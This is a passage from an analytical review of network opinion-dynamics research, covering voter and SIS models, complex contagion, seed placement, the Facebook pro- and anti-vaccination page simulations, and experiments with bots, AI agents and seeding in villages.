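Under the voter rule, without zealots, a seed with 200 links is 20 times as likely to win as one with 10. This advantage is smaller when opinions fade. *Influential spreaders for recurrent epidemics on networks* (Poux-Médard, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, 2019) studies an SIS model in which each convinced account tries once to convince each of its contacts, succeeding with probability p, and then forgets. When p is below the epidemic threshold, a seed with k links leads to accounts being convinced 1 + kp/(1 − r) times on average, counting the seed itself, where r is p divided by the threshold.

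Applied to the network with 100 hubs, their formula gives these totals:

| p as a share of the threshold | Seed is a hub (200 links) | Seed is an ordinary account (10 links) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43.9 | 3.1 | 14 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.5 |

Fast fading has the same effect as a low p, because users have less time to convince others before they lose interest. A hub is valuable because chains of conversion run through it, and fading cuts those chains short. In the bottom row, hardly any chain gets beyond the seed. A campaign made up of permanent seeds would then hold little more than part of its direct audience, and how widely it infiltrated the network would matter more than which users it reached.

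Above the threshold, where an opinion starts strongly affects its chance of spreading widely, but if it does spread widely, it reaches about the same number of people from any starting point (Min 2017, *Identifying an influential spreader from a single seed in complex networks*). *Identification of influential spreaders in complex networks* (2010) reports that the starting point makes no difference once an SIS opinion has settled at its lasting level.

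When p is twice the threshold, the approximation that Poux-Médard and colleagues use gives a hub in the example network a 90% chance of starting a lasting spread and an ordinary account an 11% chance. Their simulations matched the theory well when p was below the threshold, and less clearly when it was above. The gap is large if the seed gets only one attempt. But a permanent seed can keep trying, and an ordinary account would need about nine independent attempts on average, so a good position mainly saves time.

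In a related result, *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (2013) finds that an outside source strong enough to shift the epidemic threshold does so even if it picks its targets at random, while a weaker source can't shift it even by choosing whom to infect.

### When two fading opinions compete

Rival zealots share the users between them under the voter rule, but two SIS opinions without permanent seeds usually can't coexist. In *Winner Takes All*, Prakash, Beutel and colleagues (2012) define an opinion's strength as Λβ/μ and show that the weaker opinion disappears completely if the stronger one is above its threshold. Their proof uses the common approximation that neighbouring accounts' states are independent.

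Suppose that in a mixed population, opinion A has β/μ = 6 and opinion B has β/μ = 4. Alone, B would hold 75% of users. B needs at least a quarter of users to be undecided to maintain its numbers, because each user it convinces must, on average, convince one other before losing interest. A can keep growing until only a sixth are undecided, which leaves B losing users faster than it gains them until it dies out.

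This result does not depend on starting numbers or positions. In the simulations, each opinion began with 30 random accounts, and the stronger one won as predicted. The networks included a model of 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. Prakash and colleagues also point to search data in which Facebook overtook MySpace, and Reddit overtook Digg, after the loser had led for a time. These examples only illustrate the result, because nobody measured the sites' strength independently of which one won.

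The theorem assumes that links run both ways, that nobody holds both opinions, and that all users are equally receptive to a given opinion. A weaker opinion can survive among people who are especially open to it, or can last a long time in a part of the network with few links to the rest. The theorem also doesn't cover two equally strong opinions. If their rates are identical, the ratio between them in a mixed population stays constant, so an early lead is permanent.

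In other models, the winner can depend on starting conditions. *Dynamics of competing ideas in complex social systems* (2011) also finds that two mutually exclusive ideas never stably coexist on networks with pronounced hubs, but in some cases the winner depends on how many users each idea had at the start. Ye and Johansson (2021), in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, show how to construct networks of any size on which either side can win, depending on the initial state.

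None of these results allows for zealots, accounts that never change their minds. Adding a constant source, h, to each side of the mixed-population equations models their effect. With A and B as before, μ = 1 and h = 0.05 on each side, A holds about 81% of users, while B, the weaker opinion, avoids extinction but holds only about 2.4%.

If the two opinions have the same β and μ, the ratio of A's users to B's equals the ratio of their zealots, as in the voter model, except that some users remain undecided. The number of zealots decides the outcome only when the two messages spread about equally well. If one message spreads better, that advantage can outweigh a large difference in the number of zealots.

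### When one contact is not enough

People may hear a rumour from one contact and believe it, but want to hear from several before they change their vote. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) examines spread that requires several sources. Earlier research had stressed the value of long ties, which link people who have no contacts in common, because a single one can carry news from one community to another.

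A single long tie can't spread an opinion between communities if people need two sources. Even if everyone in the first community is convinced, the person at the far end of the tie has only one convinced contact and stays unconvinced. The opinion can cross only over a wide bridge, where several people on the near side are linked to the same people on the far side. Centola and Macy showed that replacing overlapping local ties with random long ones speeds up simple contagion, where one source is enough, but can slow complex contagion, where people need several, and eventually stop it.

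The need for several sources also changes how many committed accounts a campaign needs. In the q-voter model, a user adopts an opinion only if q randomly chosen contacts all hold it. Suppose a share z of a large, fully mixed population is committed to an opinion and everyone else starts against it, with no zealots on that side. With q = 1, the ordinary voter model, any z above zero eventually wins everyone. With q = 2, the result depends on z:

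- If 10% are committed, they win and keep only 1.7% of the other users.
- If 15% are committed, they win 5.9%.
- Above 17.2%, they win everyone.

Below the tipping point, converts are so rare that most soon meet two opponents in a row and switch back. The tipping point rises to 25% for q = 3 and about 30% for q = 4.

Xie and colleagues found a lower figure in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011). In their model, users can hold either opinion or both, and someone who hears a new opinion first adds it to the old one. A committed minority of about 10% was enough to convert everyone quickly. With a smaller minority, the time needed grew exponentially with the size of the population, so a large population would in practice never convert.

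Centola and colleagues looked for a tipping point among real people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). Members of small online groups earned money by agreeing on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began to push a different one. They overturned the convention only when they made up about a quarter of the group or more.

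The match with q = 3 means little, because the model's tipping point changes with every detail of the rule. The participants were also choosing an arbitrary name that earned them money only if others chose it too, and most people are more attached to their political opinions than to such a name.

When users need to hear an opinion from several sources before adopting it, the tipping point, if there is one, depends on the campaign's share of all users, whereas in the mixed voter model only the ratio between the two sides' zealots mattered. A campaign that can tip a group of 50 with nine accounts would need about 1.7 million accounts to tip a mixed population of ten million. Small groups whose members mostly listen to one another would therefore be far more exposed than the public as a whole.

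### Clustered or dispersed seeds?

Hołowacz and Bródka found in simulations that when people need several sources, a campaign does better by spreading its seeds out than by concentrating them, even though concentrated seeds let some users see several at once.

The simulations had 1,000 users, each with contacts in two layers, such as work and private life. On each turn, a user samples four contacts in each layer and adopts an opinion only if all eight draws agree. Users had between 2 and 25 links per layer, so there were no very large hubs, and they belonged to communities of 16 to 25 people. In the "fortress" networks, 95% of links stayed inside a community, compared with 65% in the "open" ones. Each type had three variants, which differed in whether the same people were well connected in both layers and whether the communities were the same in both.

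Everyone began undecided except the seeds, which made up 3%, 5% or 10% of users. Hołowacz and Bródka compared six ways of choosing them:

- at random;
- by number of links;
- by PageRank, which favours accounts that a random walker visits often;
- by VoteRank, which picks seeds one at a time and marks down the contacts of those already chosen;
- by k-shell, which picks accounts in the core;
- by cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

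Without random changes of mind, VoteRank did best and PageRank came next, especially with few seeds. Cliques did worst in every type of network. Core accounts also did poorly, and in the fortress networks they did about as well as random seeds or worse. The gaps were smaller in the open networks. The most resistant networks had the same communities in both layers, where a link out of a community at work led to the same people as one in private life.

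This fits Centola and Macy's argument quite well, though it goes against the intuition about placement. A cluster of seeds can convince its own community, but the opinion then stops spreading because too few links lead out. Dispersed seeds give it a start in many communities.

The test has a problem, however, because the model draws the four contacts with replacement and can pick the same person four times. A user with two contacts in each layer, one of them convinced, has a 1 in 256 chance of conversion on each turn and a 98% chance over 1,000 turns. With no random changes and no rival, converts never lose the opinion, so one convinced contact in each layer is enough given enough time. The noise-free runs are therefore closer to simple contagion than the strict rule suggests.

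Hołowacz and Bródka also ran versions in which users sometimes ignored their contacts. A user acting independently dropped an existing opinion half the time, while an undecided user adopted each of the two opinions with probability one third. When users acted independently on 3% of turns, VoteRank and PageRank lost much of their advantage, while hubs, core accounts and cliques did better than before. The abstract's claim that VoteRank "consistently outperforms" methods based on structure is too strong given this result. In a separate test that began with everyone convinced, the consensus collapsed once users acted independently on 6% to 7% of turns. The paper presents its comparisons as curves without a table of results, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

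*Strategic Promotional Campaigns for Sustainable Behaviors* (Lipiecki, 2024) avoids the repeated draws by sampling different contacts each time. It runs simulations on two real Facebook networks, one of 4,039 users and one of 5,908 politicians' pages. Everyone except the seeds began on the opposing side, and two contacts had to agree to persuade a user. "One-hop" seeding asks random people to name a contact and uses that contact as a seed. Complex centrality is a measure designed for contagion that needs reinforcement. The table shows the share of accounts that had to be permanent seeds for the typical run to reach a given level of adoption.

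| Seeds chosen by | Users, 80% adoption | Users, 95% adoption | Politicians' pages, 80% adoption | Politicians' pages, 95% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 17.5% | 30% | 7.5% | 60% |
| Complex centrality | 17.5% | 27.5% | 10% | 60% |
| PageRank | 5% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| One-hop | 10% | 12.5% | 5% | 10% |

Seeding hubs worked badly when the aim was to convince nearly everyone. Lipiecki suggests that hubs cluster in the core and leave the periphery out of reach, whereas one-hop seeding spreads the seeds out and needs almost no knowledge of the network. Whether seeds could change their minds mattered even more than where they were placed. When they could, the best method had to seed 25% of users to reach 80% adoption on the first network, five times as many as with permanent seeds. None of these runs included zealots on the opposing side.

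### Which placement advice survives?

The advice to choose hubs depends most on the rule for how opinions spread. It works in the voter model when the opinion has time to spread, and in the SIS model when a single seed has to start lasting spread. It helps less if opinions fade fast. If users need two sources and the campaign wants to win nearly all of them, picking the accounts with the most links can take several times the resources of picking contacts named by random users.

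Whether core accounts make good seeds depends on the number of seeds. *Identification of influential spreaders in complex networks* found that core accounts make the best single seeds, but several seeds do better if they are not linked to one another. In Hołowacz and Bródka's noise-free simulations, core accounts were among the worst choices.

Spreading seeds out holds up best, which is surprising because the need for several sources seemed to be the one case where it should fail. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from two simulation studies of small networks without committed opponents, and in one of them random changes of mind removed much of the benefit.

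Permanent commitment helps under every rule, but not always enough to win many users. A lone zealot who would win everyone in the voter model wins only a small, temporary following if opinions fade quickly, and practically nobody if users wait for a second source.

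## What did the study of Facebook vaccination pages find?

Facebook's vaccination pages are the main case in which researchers have run both voter and SIS models on a real platform's network. The anti-vaccination side started with fewer followers than the pro-vaccination side, yet it won most runs of two of the three models and lost most runs of the third. Its position in the network probably helped, but it also had more than twice as many pages, and the study did not separate the effects of these two advantages.

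### The pages and the forecast

Neil Johnson and colleagues collected the data for *The online competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views* (*Nature*, 2020). According to *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views* (2021), they began with a few pages about vaccination, looked up which pages the administrators had liked, and repeated the process. They then sorted the pages into three groups.

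| Pages | Number | Followers | Followers per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccination | 317 | 4.2 million | 13,100 |
| Pro-vaccination | 124 | 6.9 million | 55,100 |
| Undecided | 885 | 74.1 million | 83,900 |

One page recommends another by liking it, and posts from the liked page can then appear in the recommending page's feed. Administrators sometimes follow pages they oppose, so a like does not imply agreement. The label "undecided" does not imply that a page's administrators were weighing up the arguments. Many undecided pages were about parenting, pets or organic food and had links to one side or the other.

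The anti-vaccination pages were mostly small and sat among the undecided pages in the crowded centre of the network, while the pro-vaccination pages were mostly linked to one another at the edge. The centre here is the middle of a drawn map, which may not be the core that pruning would find. Lenti and Ruffo, who reused the data, counted 1,833 links from undecided pages to anti-vaccination pages, out of 7,484 links in all. That is about 50% more than the roughly 1,200 expected if the same links were placed at random, although the random estimate doesn't account for some pages having far more links than others.

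A later study from Johnson's laboratory, *Losing the battle over best-science guidance early in a crisis* (Illari, Johnson Restrepo and colleagues, 2021), examined how this arrangement affected the spread of COVID-19 advice to undecided pages between January and August 2020. About 7.2 million of these pages' followers were exposed to advice only from pages that were not pro-vaccination, 1.3 million only from pro-vaccination pages, and 5.4 million from both. On parenting pages, 1.1 million were exposed only from pages that were not pro-vaccination, and 503 people only from pro-vaccination pages. The 7.2 million and 1.1 million include people exposed only through other undecided pages, and "exposed" means that a linked page posted the advice, whether or not anyone read it.

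Johnson and colleagues forecast that anti-vaccination views would dominate in about ten years, which means around 2030.

### What has happened since

More than six years later, anti-vaccination views are far from dominant among the American public. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77% supported requiring vaccination for school attendance. In the same poll, 57% called childhood vaccines "very safe", compared with 54% in 2019 and a peak of 70% in 2022. Brenan's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (2026) reports that over seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, though attitudes are less favourable than in earlier decades. Behaviour has moved further in the direction of the forecast than attitudes have. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling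 childhood vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements and a major resurgence of measles.

These figures are only indirect evidence, because the forecast concerned an international network of Facebook pages. In *Complexity of the Online Distrust Ecosystem and its Evolution*, Illari, Restrepo and Johnson (2023) found that links had grown denser among anti-vaccination pages, and between them and undecided pages, despite Facebook's removals. In *Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond* (2025), they checked which of the 2019 pages were still live in June 2025. A third of the anti-vaccination pages were gone, compared with 18% of the pro-vaccination pages, and the anti-vaccination side had lost 52% of its links.

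Illari and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the 2025 paper that the network's architecture is unchanged. Their main evidence is that two maps of the network look alike, which is a weak test. The paper also gives no follower totals for 2025, the data most needed to check the forecast.

The forecast is still unresolved, and later events may make it impossible to test properly. Its data date from 2019, before the pandemic, Facebook's removals and the changes in federal vaccine policy. If anti-vaccination views did dominate by 2030, these events could explain the result just as well as the pages' network position in 2019.

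### How the simulations worked

Lenti and Ruffo took the 1,326 pages and their links as they stood in 2019 and simulated how undecided pages would respond to a piece of vaccine news. The simulation treated the 441 pages that had already taken a side as zealots, which never change their position, so only the 885 undecided pages could change.

1. One page, on either the pro- or the anti-vaccination side, learns of the news.
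2. At each step, every page picks one of its neighbours, with a probability proportional to the neighbour's number of followers. If the neighbour knows the news and the page does not, the page learns it with probability γ. In some runs, a random page can also learn it from outside the network.
3. Each originally undecided page picks a neighbour again, weighted by followers in the same way. Four times out of five it picks from the pages it recommends, and otherwise from the pages that recommend it.
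4. The page may then join a side or return to being undecided, according to the SIS, three-state voter or bilingual rule.

Weighting by followers favours pro-vaccination pages over anti-vaccination ones. If an undecided page has one average neighbour of each kind, it picks the undecided one 55% of the time, the pro-vaccination one 36% and the anti-vaccination one 9%. An anti-vaccination page has little influence on any single neighbour, so its side needs many links to compete.

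Lenti and Ruffo made both sides equally persuasive and equally likely to lose converts. They tried 45 combinations of β, the pull towards a side, and μ, the pull back to the middle. They never set μ above β, so taking a side was always at least as attractive as staying undecided. They ran each model 720 times, combining these 45 pairs with four values of γ, two settings for outside news and a first page from either side.

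| Model | A convert becomes undecided again | Undecided pages at the end | Runs won by the pro-vaccination side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | at a fixed rate | many, scattered at random | 75% |
| Three-state voter | after meeting an undecided page | none | 31% |
| Bilingual | after meeting the other side | few, between communities | 16% |

These percentages are shares of the chosen settings, not probabilities that a side would win in real life. A different range of settings would give different percentages.

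In the SIS runs, winning meant having more followers in total, including those of the pages that had already taken sides. The pro-vaccination side began 2.7 million followers ahead, and in most runs it kept its lead while losing some ground. On average, the anti-vaccination share of followers on either side rose from 37.5% to 44%. (The paper describes these as shares of pages, but the starting figure fits followers. Counted by pages, the anti-vaccination side began with 72%.)

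### Why the models disagree

Lenti and Ruffo attribute the different results to how much of the initial arrangement each model preserves. In the SIS model, converts lose interest regardless of what their neighbours think. With μ = 0.2, only about 1% of convictions last for 20 steps. An undecided page therefore chooses repeatedly, and each time it is more likely to consult a popular neighbour. This helps the pro-vaccination side, whose pages have four times as many followers on average.

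In the voter model, early gains tend to last. Anti-vaccination pages win over nearby undecided pages before the other side's opinion spreads that far. The converted pages can change back only if they meet a page that is still undecided, and such pages soon run out. Once every page in a neighbourhood has taken a side, its pages stop changing sides.

Early gains are even safer in the bilingual model, because a convert reconsiders only after encountering the opposing opinion. In the sample run Lenti and Ruffo describe, the whole central community became anti-vaccination. The pages that remained undecided surrounded it and kept the pro-vaccination opinion out.

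Comparing the three models can't prove this explanation, because they differ in more than memory. For example, undecided neighbours help push a page towards a side in the bilingual model but have no effect in the SIS model. The SIS runs alone provide better evidence, because the anti-vaccination side did better in them when μ was low, whatever the value of β. Lowering μ makes convictions last longer without changing the other rules, so this is close to a direct test of memory.

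Being first with the news seems to have mattered much less. The anti-vaccination side won 27% of SIS runs when the news started on one of its own pages and 22% when it started on an opponent's. With 360 runs in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The explanation also implies that network position matters most when people make up their minds about an issue only once. If they reconsider each time the issue comes up, having a large audience matters more than being present early among the undecided.

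### Position or number?

Lenti and Ruffo attribute the anti-vaccination side's success to its "strategic" position. But it also had 2.6 times as many pages as the pro-vaccination side, which could be an advantage in itself.

In a fully mixed population, two equally persuasive sides divide the undecided in proportion to their zealots. The anti-vaccination side has 317 of the 441 zealots, so it should win 72% of undecided pages if every page counts equally. If pages count in proportion to their followers, as they do when a page picks a neighbour in these simulations, it should win only 38%.

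The right figure for this network probably lies between 38% and 72%. A page linked to all the others would be influenced mostly by the large ones. But pages recommend fewer than six others on average, and many undecided pages may have no pro-vaccination neighbour at all. The popularity of pro-vaccination pages makes no difference to those pages, and the side with more pages is more likely to be among their neighbours. Network position had a large effect in the voter runs if the true figure is near 38%, but may have had almost none if it is near 72%.

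The SIS result is easier to judge. Weighting by followers predicts that the anti-vaccination share of followers would stay at about 38%, but it rose to 44%. Position and the number of pages together therefore added about six percentage points, a modest effect given how much better placed one side seems to be.

A reshuffling test could separate position from number:

1. Leave all 7,484 links where they are, and write each page's stance and follower count on a label.
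2. Deal the 1,326 labels out to the pages' positions at random. The anti-vaccination side still has 317 mostly small pages, but they no longer occupy their original places.
3. Run the simulations again, repeat the shuffle perhaps a thousand times, and compare the results with those from the real network.

If the anti-vaccination side still won about 69% of voter-model runs with shuffled labels, the number of pages on each side would be enough to explain its success. If it rarely won, its position in the network must have been decisive. A stricter test would swap labels only between pages with similar numbers of links, to show whether it matters which pages the anti-vaccination side is linked to, or only how many.

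A second test would give both sides the same number of zealots without moving any page in the network. It would keep a random 124 of the anti-vaccination pages as zealots and make the other 193 undecided. This is a hard test for the anti-vaccination side, whose zealots would have only about 1.6 million followers against 6.9 million for the pro-vaccination side. If the anti-vaccination side still won, that would be strong evidence that position matters, but a loss would be hard to interpret.

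The closest existing test of whether network position matters is in the 2021 study of COVID-19 advice by Illari and colleagues. They shuffled the identities of pages 1,000 times within the anti-vaccination group, the pro-vaccination group and each of 12 types of undecided page. The number of pages exposed to advice in the real network was far outside the range that shuffling produced, so the pattern of links affected who was exposed. But the description suggests that anti-vaccination pages changed places only with one another. If so, the group as a whole kept its positions, and the test shows that it matters which page holds which position without showing whether the anti-vaccination side won through position or through numbers.

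### What the pages leave out

The simulations treat each page as a single person. When an undecided page with 84,000 followers changes sides, all 84,000 count as won. In reality, a parenting page's administrator who turns against vaccines may lose readers, argue with them or persuade only a few. The follower totals may also count some people more than once, since a person can follow several pages.

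The starting position also depends on how researchers classify the pages. Later papers from Johnson's laboratory, which describe the same method and 2019 network, count 501 anti-vaccination, 211 pro-vaccination and 644 undecided pages. The total is only 30 pages higher, so most of the difference presumably comes from pages first counted as undecided. Illari and colleagues report that their expert classifiers initially disagreed on about 15% of pages. Such differences might not matter much for most network statistics, but in Lenti and Ruffo's simulations a page's label determines whether its position can ever change.

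The links also stay fixed during a run. The 2023 study found that real links between anti-vaccination and undecided pages became denser over time, which a model with fixed links can't reproduce. Lenti and Ruffo say they meant to replicate some opinion dynamics, not to predict what the real network would do. Their simulations of changes to the network have the same fixed zealots and the same uncertainty about position and number.

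The work began as Lenti's master's thesis, and a version later appeared in the *Journal of Complex Networks*. These results come from the January 2022 preprint, which has β and μ swapped in two of the models' formulas. If the voter simulations had used the printed formulas, the pull back to the middle would usually have been stronger than the pull towards either side, and many pages should have stayed undecided for a very long time. Lenti and Ruffo report that no pages were left undecided in the end, so the error is probably only in the printed formulas. The code is still worth checking before anyone repeats the study.

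## Does placement matter in experiments with people?

Experimenters can keep two sides equal in size and change only who sees whom, which researchers could not do with the Facebook data. Their experiments show that placement can matter among real people, but the effects were mostly modest, and no experimenter tried to change anyone's political beliefs.

### The voter game

Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, recruited 2,520 people online to play a "voter game". Each game had 24 players in two parties of 12 and lasted four minutes. Players could change their intended vote at any time while watching a live poll of only the players they were linked to. They knew the poll was a sample. Players decided for themselves how to react, so despite its name, the game didn't impose the voter model's copying rule.

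A party needed 60% of the final vote to win. Each member of the winning party earned 2 units, each member of the losing party earned 0.5, and no one earned anything in a deadlock. So a player whose party was about to lose could gain by switching sides. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reports that about half of players did so when their poll predicted that the other party would win. Otherwise, they almost always voted for their own party.

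A party therefore benefits when many of its opponents see polls in which it is ahead. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, with polls in the game taking the place of districts. In ordinary gerrymandering, mapmakers draw districts so that one party wins many seats narrowly while the other wins a few by large margins.

Influence assortment measures how far a player's poll favours the player's own party. Let Δ be the share of the poll that belongs to that party. The player's assortment is Δ if Δ is at least 1/2; otherwise it is −(1 − Δ), the negative of the opposing party's share. The score jumps at Δ = 1/2 because Stewart and colleagues assume that players are strongly drawn to the majority they see. (They count an evenly split poll as zero, although their printed formula gives 1/2.) A party's influence gap is its members' average assortment minus its opponents' average.

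Here is a small example with three yellow players and three purple ones:

| Player | Sees | Own party's share of the poll | Influence assortment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | Y2, Y3, P1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Y2 | Y1, Y3, P2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Y3 | P1, P2, P3 | 0 | −1 |
| P1 | Y1, Y2, P3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| P2 | Y1, Y2, P3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| P3 | Y3, P1, P2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Yellow's average is (2/3 + 2/3 − 1)/3 = 1/9 and purple's is (−2/3 − 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = −2/9, so yellow has an influence gap of 1/3. The parties are the same size and every player appears in exactly three polls, so no player is a hub. Yet four of the six players see a yellow majority. Purple wastes some of its influence on Y3, who sees three purple players when two would be enough for a majority.

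### What happened in the games

Stewart and colleagues ran at least 20 games in each of four altered conditions and compared them with games in which every poll was evenly balanced.

| Network | Mean vote share | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Links favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Bots favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | 51% | 15% |
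| Both parties have well-placed bots | 50% | 0% |

The vote share is that of the favoured party, or of the yellow party where the network favoured neither.

The party favoured by the links received 57% of the vote on average (95% confidence interval 53% to 60%) and won significantly more often than its opponent. Every player appeared in the same number of polls, so this is fairly clean evidence that the pattern of links alone can shift a vote.

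The evidence on bots is weaker. Six of the 24 players were zealot bots, which never compromise, and their placement gave one party an influence gap about as large as the one from favourable links. The shift to 53% was statistically significant, but the rise in that party's wins was not. Fewer than one game in five had a winner, which left little chance of detecting a difference in wins. The experiment also had no condition with randomly placed bots, so the three extra percentage points could come partly from having zealots in the network, wherever they sit.

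When both sides had well-placed bots, every game ended in deadlock and no human player received a payoff. In the voter model, two sides that both adapt also cancel out each other's advantage, but without any loss to the users.

Stewart and colleagues then simulated the same behaviour on larger networks with hubs. Information gerrymandering could skew the vote by as much as 40% between parties of equal size, and could let a party half the size of its rival win. The researchers also measured influence gaps in real networks. Links among political blogs in 2004 and Twitter users in 2010 favoured Republicans, while patterns of news reading in 2016 favoured Democrats. These measurements don't show that the gaps changed any votes.

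### How the game differs from political belief

Players in the voter game switch sides to avoid ending up with nothing, not because they have changed their minds. They would still prefer their own party to win, since that pays four times as much. The network affects what they expect others to do. The game is a reasonable model of tactical voting, or of a legislator deciding whether to accept a compromise.

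The game is a poor model of how people come to believe that a vaccine is dangerous. People aren't paid for sharing that belief with 60% of the public, and there is no deadline by which they must agree or all lose out. The players had also belonged to their party for only a few minutes, while many people have held their political views for decades.

The theory behind the game predicts that the network should stop mattering when players would rather see a deadlock than a win for the other side. These players vote for their own party regardless of the polls, so they behave as zealots. The game probably overstates how far a network could move such partisans. It also has no undecided players, because everyone starts with a side.

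### Bots in good and bad positions

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) directly tested where to place bots meant to help people coordinate. Groups of 20 had five minutes to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked players had the same one. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and their pay depended on how quickly the whole group finished.

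In most groups, three bots replaced three people. The bots took the positions with the most links, the positions with the fewest links, or random positions. They normally chose the colour that reduced clashes with their neighbours, but some picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. 4,000 people took part in 230 groups, including 30 without bots and 20 for each combination of position and randomness.

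Only one of the nine combinations made a significant difference on its own. With central bots that acted randomly 10% of the time, the median group finished in 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for groups without bots. The random moves helped groups escape arrangements that no single player could improve but that still contained a clash. The same bots had no significant effect at the edge of the network or in random positions.

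One success in nine comparisons could be luck. If the bots had no effect, at least one comparison would look this strong about 13% of the time. But a joint test of all the groups also found a difference, which makes luck less likely.

The result is harder to apply to persuasion because players had to choose a different colour from their neighbours, not the same one. In the condition closest to having zealots, three central positions kept a fixed colour known to fit a solution. These positions helped about as much as the slightly random bots. Shirado and Christakis tried fixed colours only at the centre, so the experiment doesn't show whether zealots need to be there.

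### Recent experiments with AI participants

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put artificial accounts among people but varied factors other than network position. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of AI agents in each group from zero to three quarters. Over 40 rounds, participants described the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners and saw how their partners had described it.

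Agreement rose, fell and then recovered as the share of agents grew. Compared with all-human groups, the final descriptions were 8% more alike when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23% less alike when they made up a third. Agreement recovered when agents made up three quarters, but people had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape.

Chen and colleagues also told some agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, in groups where a third of the members were agents. Agreement fell by nearly 10%, while the agents' influence on the underlying ideas more than doubled relative to their influence on the words. Stubborn agents thus gained influence but reduced consensus, much as zealot bots did in the voter game. Because partners were random, no agent had a better position than another.

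Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a network of 25 positions in a grid. Participants rewrote their neighbours' statements about whether red meat causes disease. Opinions ended up less divided when half the participants were AI than when all were human. But the researchers ran each of these two conditions only once, and they asked people to express the group's likely view, not their own. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) let people choose whom to follow after seeing one another's judgements, so it is more relevant to how links form than to which positions are best.

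In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from either an account that looked human or an obvious bot. The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments. The awards did not make recipients more active, and a bot's message saying they had won a lottery seemed to make them slightly less active. An award is a much weaker influence than a conversation with a persuasive AI, so this result is weak evidence about how such conversations affect people.

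### Choosing seeds in villages

Field trials of seeding offer better evidence on position, although their seeds were people. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a trial with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Some households received monthly counselling for 22 months on maternal and child health, including breastfeeding, handwashing and treating diarrhoea. The share of households counselled ranged from none to all, depending on the village.

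In half the villages, the researchers chose these households at random. In the other half, they picked random households but counselled one of each household's social contacts instead. This is essentially the one-hop seeding that did well in Lipiecki's simulations. It tends to find well-connected people, because someone with many friends is more likely to be named as a friend.

Airoldi and Christakis measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and behaviour among all residents, and asked how many households each method had to reach to match the result of treating everyone. Choosing contacts was clearly more efficient on 34 measures, where it needed 7.4 percentage points fewer households on average. When the analysis allowed for how much counselling households actually received, choosing contacts did better on 93 measures, but by only 2.9 points.

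The effect on households that received no counselling is the purest measure of contagion. The contact method matched random seeding's effect on these households while counselling just 1.5 percentage points fewer households, on average across 113 measures. The advantage was larger where the programme reached only 5% or 10% of households, which is closer to the reach of a small campaign. Position may not explain all of the advantage, since Airoldi and Christakis suggest that people named as friends may also be more charismatic or more open to new ideas.

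Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, found larger differences in Malawi. They trained two farmers in each of 200 villages in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised the trained farmers' yields by an estimated 44%, but almost nobody in the area used it. There were four ways of choosing the two farmers, each used in 50 villages:

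| Choice of the two seeds | Average contacts of each seed | Villages where another farmer adopted, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural advisers' usual choice | 13 and 10 | 42% | 54% |
| Best if farmers need two sources | 17 and 13 | 67% | 85% |
| Best if one source is enough | 17 and 7 | 58% | 73% |
| Chosen by where households live | 9 and 6 | 53% | 73% |

The "two sources" method usually picked two central farmers with contacts in common. In the third year, 11% of farmers in those villages used pit planting, compared with 7.5% in villages where advisers had chosen the seed farmers. This difference could be due to chance. Good placement therefore did more to get adoption started than to spread it widely.

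The trial also supports the idea that people often need more than one source. In the first year, farmers linked to both seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers linked to neither. A link to one seed made almost no difference. In the second year, adoption was 3.9 points higher among farmers with two links and 1.2 points higher among those with one, but these estimates are too uncertain to tell apart.

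The bottom row of the table shows that seeds chosen by location had fewer contacts than the advisers' choices, yet more of their villages had an adopter by the third year. Being central therefore can't be the whole explanation. The trial also doesn't settle whether seeds should be close together or far apart. Two central farmers did better than one central and one peripheral farmer, but not significantly. Every village had exactly two seeds, so the trial can't show whether a few more would have made up for poor placement.

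A political campaign would face very different conditions from those in the villages. The seeds were neighbours with useful, accurate information, and nobody was campaigning against them. They also weren't zealots, since only 30% of the trained farmers used pit planting in the first year.

### Do real votes fit the voter model?

Election results resemble the output of a voter model in some respects. Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, studied US presidential results by county from 1980 to 2012. Their simulated voters copied people in the counties where they lived or worked, with commuting patterns taken from census data. Random noise represented all other influences, including local media.

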